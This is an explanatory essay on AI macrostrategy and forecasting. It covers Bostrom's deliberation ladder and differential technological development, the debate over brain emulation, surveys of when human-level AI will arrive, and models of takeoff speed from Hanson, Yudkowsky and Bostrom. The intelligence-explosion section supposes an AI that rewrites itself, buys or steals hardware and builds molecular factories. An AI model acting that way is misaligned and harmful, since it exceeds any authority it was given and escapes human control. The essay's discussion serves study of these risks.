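In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compared a crucial consideration to a hiker's discovery that the magnet in a compass has come loose. The hiker may have been working out the best route and how much water to carry, but that work is useless if the needle does not point north. Bostrom used the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in opposite directions.

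His main example was whether people worried about existential risk should support more funding for nanotechnology. Much of the reasoning comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986).

| Consideration | What to do about extra funding |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Support it |
| It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. | Do not support it |
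| Someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first. | Support it |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare. | Do not support it |
| Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer. | Support it at once |
| Superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the reverse, so it should come first. | Oppose it |
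| Opposing it would antagonise scientists, and a small group could not slow it much anyway. | Do not oppose it; work with the scientists on safeguards |

Bostrom saw no reason to think that the ladder ended there. None of the seven points is obviously wrong, and several could be true at once. But each one settles the matter until the next appears, and nobody has estimated how large any of the effects would be. On the ladder, a small loss of goodwill among scientists outweighs a large change in the risk of extinction, though it should not.

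The fifth point is to start a dangerous project to frighten people into preparing for it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classed this as a "second-guessing" argument, in which the speaker exploits other people's irrationality instead of telling them honestly what the danger is. He did not endorse such arguments and warned that their widespread use would make it harder for anyone to be believed.

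Bostrom gave two reasons why such reversals happen so often in macrostrategy. The first was that billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have learned from the results, but nobody has any experience of steering a civilisation over millions of years. He also thought that humanity might be close enough to a turning point, such as superintelligence, to see roughly what will matter, but still too far away to know what to do about it.

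Bostrom took his suggested approach from chess programs. A chess program cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position with a rough formula based on factors such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. Bostrom wanted a similar formula for the long-term future. For the overall goal he used Maxipok, the rule of thumb of maximising the probability of an OK outcome. He then looked for more concrete goals that people could recognise from a distance and be fairly sure were good. "Maximise expected value" fails because it does not help people judge a particular action. The number of people in a room also fails, because although it is easy to count, we don't know whether more would be better.

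He guessed, very tentatively, that slower progress in computer hardware would be good, since faster computers would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. He also guessed that it would be better for AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would, for work on controlling AI to go faster, and for countries to cooperate more. Ideally, the leading AI project would be years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. He could not tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad.

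### Which technologies should come first

Several of these guesses apply differential technological development, which Bostrom had proposed in 2002. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that even if continued research will eventually produce every important technology, it still matters when each one arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. He was answering the common objection that holding a technology back is pointless because somebody will build it if it is possible. He added that scientists hardly ever call it futile to influence research when someone proposes to increase their funding.

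The order in which technologies arrive matters most when one can protect against another. Humanity has to survive the arrival of superintelligence whether it comes before or after nanotechnology, but if it comes first, it can help with nanotechnology. For this reason, Bostrom argued in 2002 for developing superintelligence early. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the passage and doubts that many people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of differential technological development.

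By 2014 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come later. His 2002 argument works if superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but people may need decades to learn how to control it. He had applied the same principle to the same technology both times and reached opposite conclusions. This suggests that he was willing to change his mind when his reasoning required it, but also that a policy based on his 2002 conclusion would have been a mistake by his own later judgement.

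To decide whether delaying superintelligence was worthwhile, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. For example, the longer humanity stays on one planet, the greater the chance that a large asteroid will hit it. A step risk comes from a particular transition, and hurrying may not reduce it, just as running twice as fast does not make a minefield half as dangerous. Bostrom thought the state risk over a decade was very low, and that ten more years of preparation might make the transition to superintelligence much safer.

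Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reported an objection to this from Kenzi Amodei in *Superintelligence 27* (2015). Amodei drew on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. She argued that a runaway AI is a poor candidate for whatever stops civilisations from spreading across the stars, because it would probably spread through space itself and be just as visible as its makers. If the obstacle lies in our future, it may therefore come before advanced AI, in which case waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom thought. One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising the universe.

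Nielsen's more basic worry is that it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield seems defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to attack first. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Some cases are easy, such as flame-retardant building materials, but the principle is meant to guide choices about new technologies, whose long-run effects are the hardest to predict. The principle has spread anyway, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, now applies a version of it to AI policy.

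### Should brain emulation come before AI?

Muehlhauser used whole brain emulation as his test case in 2012, and Bostrom and his colleagues analysed it in particular detail. The question was whether people should fund emulation research in the hope that emulations would come before AI.

*Superintelligence 27* notes in its summary that the most obvious advantage of emulations, inheriting human values, is not guaranteed. A rough copy might do useful work without keeping the original person's character, and humans are often not very nice. Another advantage is that we know more about how human minds perform than about how an AI would. But we know much less about how human minds would perform after someone modified them, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand.

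Emulations might also make the transition to superintelligence slower, since at first they would be faster and more numerous than humans without being much cleverer. A slower transition would leave more time to respond, but would also make it more likely that several rival powers would emerge. Grace was not convinced that the transition would be slower.

Even if the transition to emulations went well, there would probably be a second transition later, to a more powerful AI, and humanity would have to survive both. The second might be easier than going straight to AI, because fast-thinking emulations would be closer to the AI in ability and so better able to control it. The group that led in emulation might also have a long enough lead to build AI without rushing. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but that its effect on the total danger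 from both was unclear.

All of this assumes that emulation research would produce emulations and not the brain-inspired AI that Muehlhauser had warned of in his list. Bostrom called this kind of AI neuromorphic. He thought it could well be more dangerous than an AI designed from scratch, and that it had a good chance of arriving before a full emulation. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that attempts at emulation would "probably spill over" into neuromorphic AI.

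Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's chance of surviving is 80% if emulation comes first, 60% if the first machine is an AI designed from scratch and 40% if it is neuromorphic AI. Suppose also that an AI designed from scratch would come first without emulation research, and that the research would lead to either emulation or neuromorphic AI. The research is then worth funding only if emulation is the more likely result. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom's best guess was that emulation should not get more funding, although he said that people at FHI had many different views. The case for funding it is stronger for someone who doubts that humans can learn to control AI directly and who expects emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time.

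Bostrom was keener on improving human intelligence biologically, for example through genetic selection. Cleverer people would build AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, but they would also prepare faster. He thought controlling AI depended on insight even more than building it did, because there would be little room for trial and error, so greater intelligence should help safety work more than it helped AI development.

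### Problems with the method

Bostrom's 2003 figures can make almost any action seem important. A one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁸ lives is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, which is more than a hundred million times the world's population. But nobody can measure a probability that small, so the result depends on a made-up number. The same action might also increase the risk of extinction by just as much, and nobody can show that it doesn't.

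The case for AI strategy research can be made without such numbers. If advanced AI has, say, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and only a few dozen people are studying how to prevent one, a few more might make a significant difference, and the lives of people already alive would be enough to justify the cost. But this argument needs evidence about how large the risk is and whether research reduces it, which *Astronomical Waste* does not provide.

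Long arguments are also fragile. *Superintelligence 27* warns readers to "beware of brittle arguments" in the chapter on hardware and brain emulation. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about a third. Bostrom advised people not to change their plans as much as a new argument seems to require, because another argument may soon point the other way.

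He proposed handling disagreement about ethics with an imaginary parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. This prevents a theory from prevailing just because it involves the largest numbers. But people still have to decide how many delegates each theory gets, and the outcome of the bargaining is hard to predict. Some later critics went further and attacked longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, as the field's ideology.

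The most practical worry is that someone who took possible indirect effects seriously in every decision could hardly do anything. Bostrom's example was a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that staff no longer have to type every address. The list seems useful, but it might make the world worse by slightly speeding up AI. Bostrom said he had no "crisp answer", but he suggested avoiding hasty and irreversible actions, and giving more weight to nearer and more ordinary goals while the larger ones remained unclear.

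In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also proposed a test for choosing problems. The solution should be needed before an intelligence explosion, it should be good in a wide range of scenarios, and a little extra effort should make a noticeable difference. World peace fails the last part because many people already work on it and the obstacles are large. He thought strategic analysis and capacity building passed. Strategic analysis is the search for more crucial considerations, and capacity building is the development of a community of capable researchers and well-informed donors who could change direction as they learned more.

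Bostrom's argument that the world needs more strategy research is reasonable, since so few people had studied these questions that important discoveries might have been easy to make. But he had suggested in the same book that self-interest leads scientists to believe that research is always good, and one could say the same of a strategy researcher who calls for more strategy research. The value of building capacity is less certain. The book that brought new people into AI safety may also have encouraged others to build advanced AI, and Bostrom accepted that a later consideration could show that building capacity had been wrong.

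He also pointed out that analysis is useful only if people act on it. He imagined a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on an AI that is finally beginning to work, when someone discovers that a completely different design would be a bit safer. He wanted AI projects that would abandon their work in that situation, but admitted that such institutions would not be easy to build.

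## Estimating when human-level AI would arrive

Because the choice of strategy depended on timing, researchers tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. They extrapolated the growth of computing power, surveyed experts, studied old predictions, and split the question into smaller, easier ones. They did not agree on what "human-level" meant. In some surveys it meant AI that could do most jobs, and in others every task or only mental work, so the dates can't be compared without knowing which definition each survey used.

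### Extrapolating computer hardware

In his 1998 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom estimated how much computing the human brain does, then worked out when computers would catch up. He multiplied four rough figures:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and counted each bit as one computer operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. His lower estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had studied the retina. Engineers could already program a computer to find the edges in an image, which is part of what the retina does. Moravec calculated how much computing this took per neuron, scaled it up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ operations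 a second.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. According to Moore's law, computing power doubles at regular intervals, and Bostrom tried intervals of 12 and 18 months. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to 1.5 × 10¹².

| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 12 months | Date if doubling takes 18 months |
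|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom's published dates were 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one. The upper dates match the unrounded figure, so he apparently calculated them before rounding. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to a machine as fast as the best supercomputer.

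A fast enough computer also needs software. Bostrom expected engineers to copy the brain's learning rules, then let an artificial neural network learn from cameras and microphones much as a child does. He thought the brain might use only two or three such rules. In one experiment, the hearing area of newborn ferrets learned to process vision, which suggests that much of the cortex is general-purpose. His "wild guess" was that in about fifteen years, around 2012, neuroscientists would know enough to copy the rules.

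The hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Both dates fall within Bostrom's ranges, although he doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond 2012. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, and high-end graphics cards reached roughly his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second early in that decade.

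But human-level AI did not arrive when Blue Gene/L passed the lower estimate, and Bostrom noted in a postscript that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A fast enough computer can't run a mind until someone knows what program to run, and finding that program may take far more computing than running it. Even the upper estimate depended on how much detail of each neuron matters. Simulating a whole brain in the much finer detail that the Blue Brain project aimed for would have taken about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

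Bostrom was fairly clear about these limits. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* he was almost certain that brain-equivalent hardware would exist well before 2050, but wrote that how long the software would take was harder to analyse rigorously. The abstract of the original paper had outlined "the case for believing" in superintelligence by about 2033. In another postscript to that paper, added in 2008, he explained that one could also make a case against, and that he put the probability below 50%.

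### Asking the experts

Surveys don't require a model of the brain, but their answers depended heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, most of them presumably enthusiasts for it, gave an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040.

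FHI ran a poll at its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked in what year the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The answers for a 50% chance ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never happen.

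The form included a question about how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One result is almost no evidence of how well the group could forecast, let alone over forty years. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey "an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and advised treating it with considerable skepticism.

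In the best-known survey of the period, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They first published a short version of the results in 2014. They worried that the phrase "human-level" would annoy people, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as AI able to do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing, if science continued "without major negative disruption".

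| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
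| All | 170 of about 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 2040 in the bottom row, often quoted as the view of AI experts, is weighted heavily toward attendees of the general-intelligence conferences, who supplied 42% of the responses and believed the field should be pursuing general AI. Both groups of mainstream AI researchers said 2050. The averages also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% date. Counting those answers as a very late year would move the median for 90% past 2075.

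Sceptics may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, but only three responded. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI sooner than their colleagues, while the third person's date for an even chance was 55 years later than the philosophers' median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, but they admitted that three people were too few to settle the question.

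The definition was ambiguous, which they noticed only afterwards. "Most human professions" could mean more than half of all kinds of job or the jobs that most people do, and a machine might manage one long before the other.

They also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science was chosen by 48%, artificial neural networks by 40%, faster hardware by 37% and large datasets by 36%. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks trained with a great deal of hardware and data. Most respondents did not pick this approach, even though it was starting to overtake the others. The choice of approach made no noticeable difference to the dates people gave.

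Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. Respondents on average gave a 31% probability that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity in the long run. Müller and Bostrom took this, together with the dates, as reason enough to study the risks. If serious researchers think something dangerous may well happen within decades, it makes sense to look into it even if their dates are poor.

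By January 2015 AI Impacts had found twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, reviewed such surveys in 2016 and identified three common faults: the respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not chosen by an objective standard. It thought that only the survey of the 100 most-cited researchers avoided all three, which made the 29 responses to that survey the strongest evidence available.

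### The 2016 survey and its two answers

Katja Grace and her colleagues, including Dafoe, surveyed a much larger and more ordinary group of researchers. They wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) kept the term HLMI but gave it a much stricter definition, which required unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Researchers from Asia expected it in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74.

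The survey also asked about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years. This is hard to reconcile with the HLMI forecast. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should also be better and cheaper at every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the forecast put it 77 years later. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what companies would do.

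Perhaps people picture laboratory tests when they hear "tasks" and real surgeons or teachers when they hear "occupations". If so, it's not obvious which picture gives the better forecast. The gap shows that many respondents had no settled date in mind, and that a question's wording could change the result by more than a working lifetime.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Some people had to name the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others had to give probabilities for fixed future years. Those given fixed years tended to expect AI later. The analysts calculated the "45 years" figure rather than taking it from a typical researcher's answer. They fitted a smooth probability curve to the three points each person gave, then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that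 both steps involve judgement. For example, averaging the curves gives a few people who are sure that AI will come very soon or very late more influence on the result than taking a median would.

### The record of past predictions

Surveys can't show whether people are good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tried to find out in *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

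Few of these were tidy probability estimates, so Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year. They used the midpoint for a range, the median for a group of experts, and the year with a 50% probability where someone gave one. They had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. The pattern held for recent predictions as well as old ones that had already failed. Forecasts that stay at "about twenty years" for half a century are probably not based on much knowledge of AI. Twenty years may just be a convenient distance, near enough to be exciting but too far away to embarrass the forecaster soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives,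 in time to save them, and found no support for it.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, which seemed to show that expertise was useless for predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016 Grace discovered that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. The published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. This could misclassify AI researchers who gave detailed arguments as non-experts, and laypeople who relied on an expert's opinion as experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

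AI Impacts sorted the people again by occupation and found that researchers working on general AI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers, while people outside both AI and futurism tended to expect it later still. People who volunteered predictions in public also gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, probably because someone who expects nothing to happen for a century has less reason to write about it. These corrections remove the evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but they don't show that the experts were right. The groups could differ because optimists choose to work on general AI.

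The clustering at 15 to 25 years did not depend on the faulty column. It was the finding other researchers took most seriously, and Müller and Bostrom repeated a version of it as a warning at the start of their paper.

### Splitting the question into parts

The Singularity Institute's website The Uncertain Future asked visitors how long computers would keep getting cheaper, how much computing power it would take to match a brain, how likely a war or another disaster was to stop research, and whether biologically enhanced scientists might speed research up. Visitors could read what specialists thought before answering, and they often answered by drawing a probability curve. The site then combined their answers into a curve for when human-level AI would arrive.

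As a simplified example, suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the hardware will be good enough by a certain year, a 90% chance that no disaster will have stopped research, and, given both, a 50% chance that programmers will have found the right software. The chance of human-level AI by then is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%. If brain emulation offers a separate route with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%, and the total rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49%.

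Breaking the forecast into parts makes people's reasoning more consistent. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive by 2040 but gives low odds to every route to it will see the contradiction. Two people who disagree can also find out whether they disagree about neuroscience or about nuclear war. But no one had good evidence about the software. In the example, lowering the 50% estimate for software to 10% cuts the total from 49% to about 23%, so a precise-looking curve depends mostly on a guess. Multiplying the numbers also gives the wrong answer if people treat the parts as independent, since a breakthrough in neuroscience would help both emulation and ordinary AI.

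The institute meant the site to help visitors build a mathematically consistent model of what they already believed, and did not present it as its own forecast. If events show that a visitor was wrong, that is hardly evidence against the site.

### What has happened since

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when AI Impacts received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. That is low, but a larger survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%, according to Grace's 2025 FAQ on the survey's methods. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the 2023 median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, and the answers for full automation were still about 69 years later. The expert consensus on HLMI had not been very firm, since the date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022 but then came forward by 13 years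 in a single year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

The surveys also included questions about particular abilities, some of which have already been resolved. In 2016 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots could do it by 2023. The forecast for AI routinely proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was about 2060. In a later wave of more than 1,000 researchers, in December 2024, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September result holds, the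 2024 median was about 28 years too late.

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was mainly checking forecasts from 2025, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters had expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

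Part of his explanation applies to any forecast that extends a trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it would slow partway back to its earlier rate. He had also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may next double to 8%, so early progress looks much smaller than it is.

Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might come by 2030, so he had some interest in finding that others were too cautious. But he also reports his own misses, and the scores are easy to check. The confident predictions about AI in the 1950s and 1960s erred in the other direction and were far too early. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Recent forecasts have been much less accurate about AI's test performance than about its economic effects.

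That difference matters for the dates in the older surveys, which define human-level AI by the work it can do. Müller and Bostrom asked about most human professions, many of which are physical, and Grace asked about every task. AI has not met either standard. The years for a 10% chance have mostly passed, including 2022 for Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and about 2025 for the 2016 survey. This is hardly evidence against the forecasts, since they implied a 90% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by those years. The years for an even chance, which run from 2040 to 2061, are still to come. The speed of progress in mathematics and programming suggests that those dates are too late, but progress in other kinds of work may be slower.

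Forecasters still disagree by decades. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly one that a company would dismiss its human researchers to keep, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes a panel of experts and superforecasters whose median date in spring 2026 was 2050 for a broader kind of AI, one that could outdo top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. In 2013, the most-cited researchers also gave 2050, but for a machine that only had to match a typical human, though in most professions, including physical ones.

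## Modelling how fast AI might improve itself

Even if researchers knew when AI would reach human level, they would still not know how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this transition the takeoff. He classed it as slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was improbable.

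Strategy researchers cared about speed because it affected their answers to many other questions. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence almost half a year before anyone else, and outsiders have no time to object, copy it or pass a law. A mistake in the machine's goals may also be permanent, because nobody can fix it in a later version. If takeoff lasts twenty years, a six-month lead hardly matters. Several companies and governments go through the transition together, engineers learn from accidents with weaker systems, and courts and regulators have time to act. People who expected a fast takeoff therefore concentrated on what the first project would build, while those who expected a slow one had more reason to study institutions.

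### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog Overcoming Bias to debate how fast AI might improve itself. MIRI later collected their posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools do sometimes improve one another in rapid bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

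The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start on self-improving tools could let a small group overtake everyone else, this group should have done very well, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

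Hanson's wider case came from economic history, which he divided into growth modes, long periods with a roughly steady growth rate. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialisation. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

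But he doubted that one team would own it. Farming and industry had produced much less dominant winners than the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival form. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors. Shared standards make copying easier, and competitors who depend on one another for supplies also share in a winner's gains.

Yudkowsky agreed that such factors affect how far a winner can pull ahead, but added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought farming set "too low a standard" as a comparison, and looked instead to the origin of life and the human brain. Agriculture, science and computers all made people more productive, but none of them let people enlarge their brains or rewrite how they work. Even with better tools, Engelbart's engineers in 1968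 still had the same minds. An AI that could program could improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to be local as well as fast because the AI might go through many such steps on its own hardware before the rest of the economy could respond.

Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Much of their disagreement was about whether intelligence depends on a few big discoveries, which one group could make and keep, or on many small ones. The historical evidence supported Hanson, but it consisted of three transitions, none of which involved machines that could redesign themselves. Yudkowsky proposed a plausible mechanism that nobody had seen work at the speed he expected.

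### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the problem in a form that evidence could help to settle. An AI can use its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These make it more intelligent, and it can then repeat the process. The key issue is how much extra intelligence each round yields, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Existing models of growth did not cover this. Hanson had modelled an economy in which owners of computers could turn them into skilled workers by running brain emulations. He found that the economy would double within months, but the workers in his model never became smarter than people.

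Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. In Fermi's reactor, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Fermi knew this because he understood uranium, but someone who had only extended the graph of past neutron levels would have had no warning. Yudkowsky thought that people who predicted AI progress from past economic growth were extending a graph in the same way,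 though he did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

He then described three possible worlds. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain is much harder to find than the last. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back only the base-10 logarithm, 3. If it adds those 3 units to the original 1,000, its return rises to 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. In such a world, millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.

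In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. Any one AI contributes only a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. In this scenario, the first AI to reach this point rewrites its own software and buys or steals more hardware. By the time the easy gains run out, it can predict the structures of proteins, and it uses this ability to build molecular factories and then much faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, before any such explosion, and it was a narrow system that could not improve itself.

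Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to require exponentially more effort. He called this version "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a more careful analysis supported the same conclusion. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to improvement by natural selection, and a mind that tries to redesign itself might find improvement easier or harder.

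Yudkowsky wanted everyone in the debate to write down a curve for these returns and specify which historical observations would prove it wrong. He presented this as an open problem and did not expect that anyone could calculate when an explosion would occur.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

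Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The system improves twice as fast if the effort doubles or the resistance halves. At first people supply the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system itself supplies most of it, so making the system smarter also increases the effort.

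Let I be the system's intelligence and R its recalcitrance, both equal to 1 at the crossover. Assume that effort is proportional to I and that intelligence initially grows at 10% a year. Then dI/dt = 0.1 × I / R, and the path of growth depends on how R changes as I rises.

| Recalcitrance | dI/dt | Years to reach I = 2 | Years to reach I = 4 | Years to reach I = 8 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
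| Constant (R = 1) | 0.1 × I | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | Exponential |
| Falls as I rises (R = 1/I) | 0.1 × I² | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | Without limit before year 10 |
| Rises in proportion to I (R = I) | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 70 | Linear |
| Rises with the square of I (R = I²) | 0.1 / I | 15 | 75 | 315 | Slower and slower |

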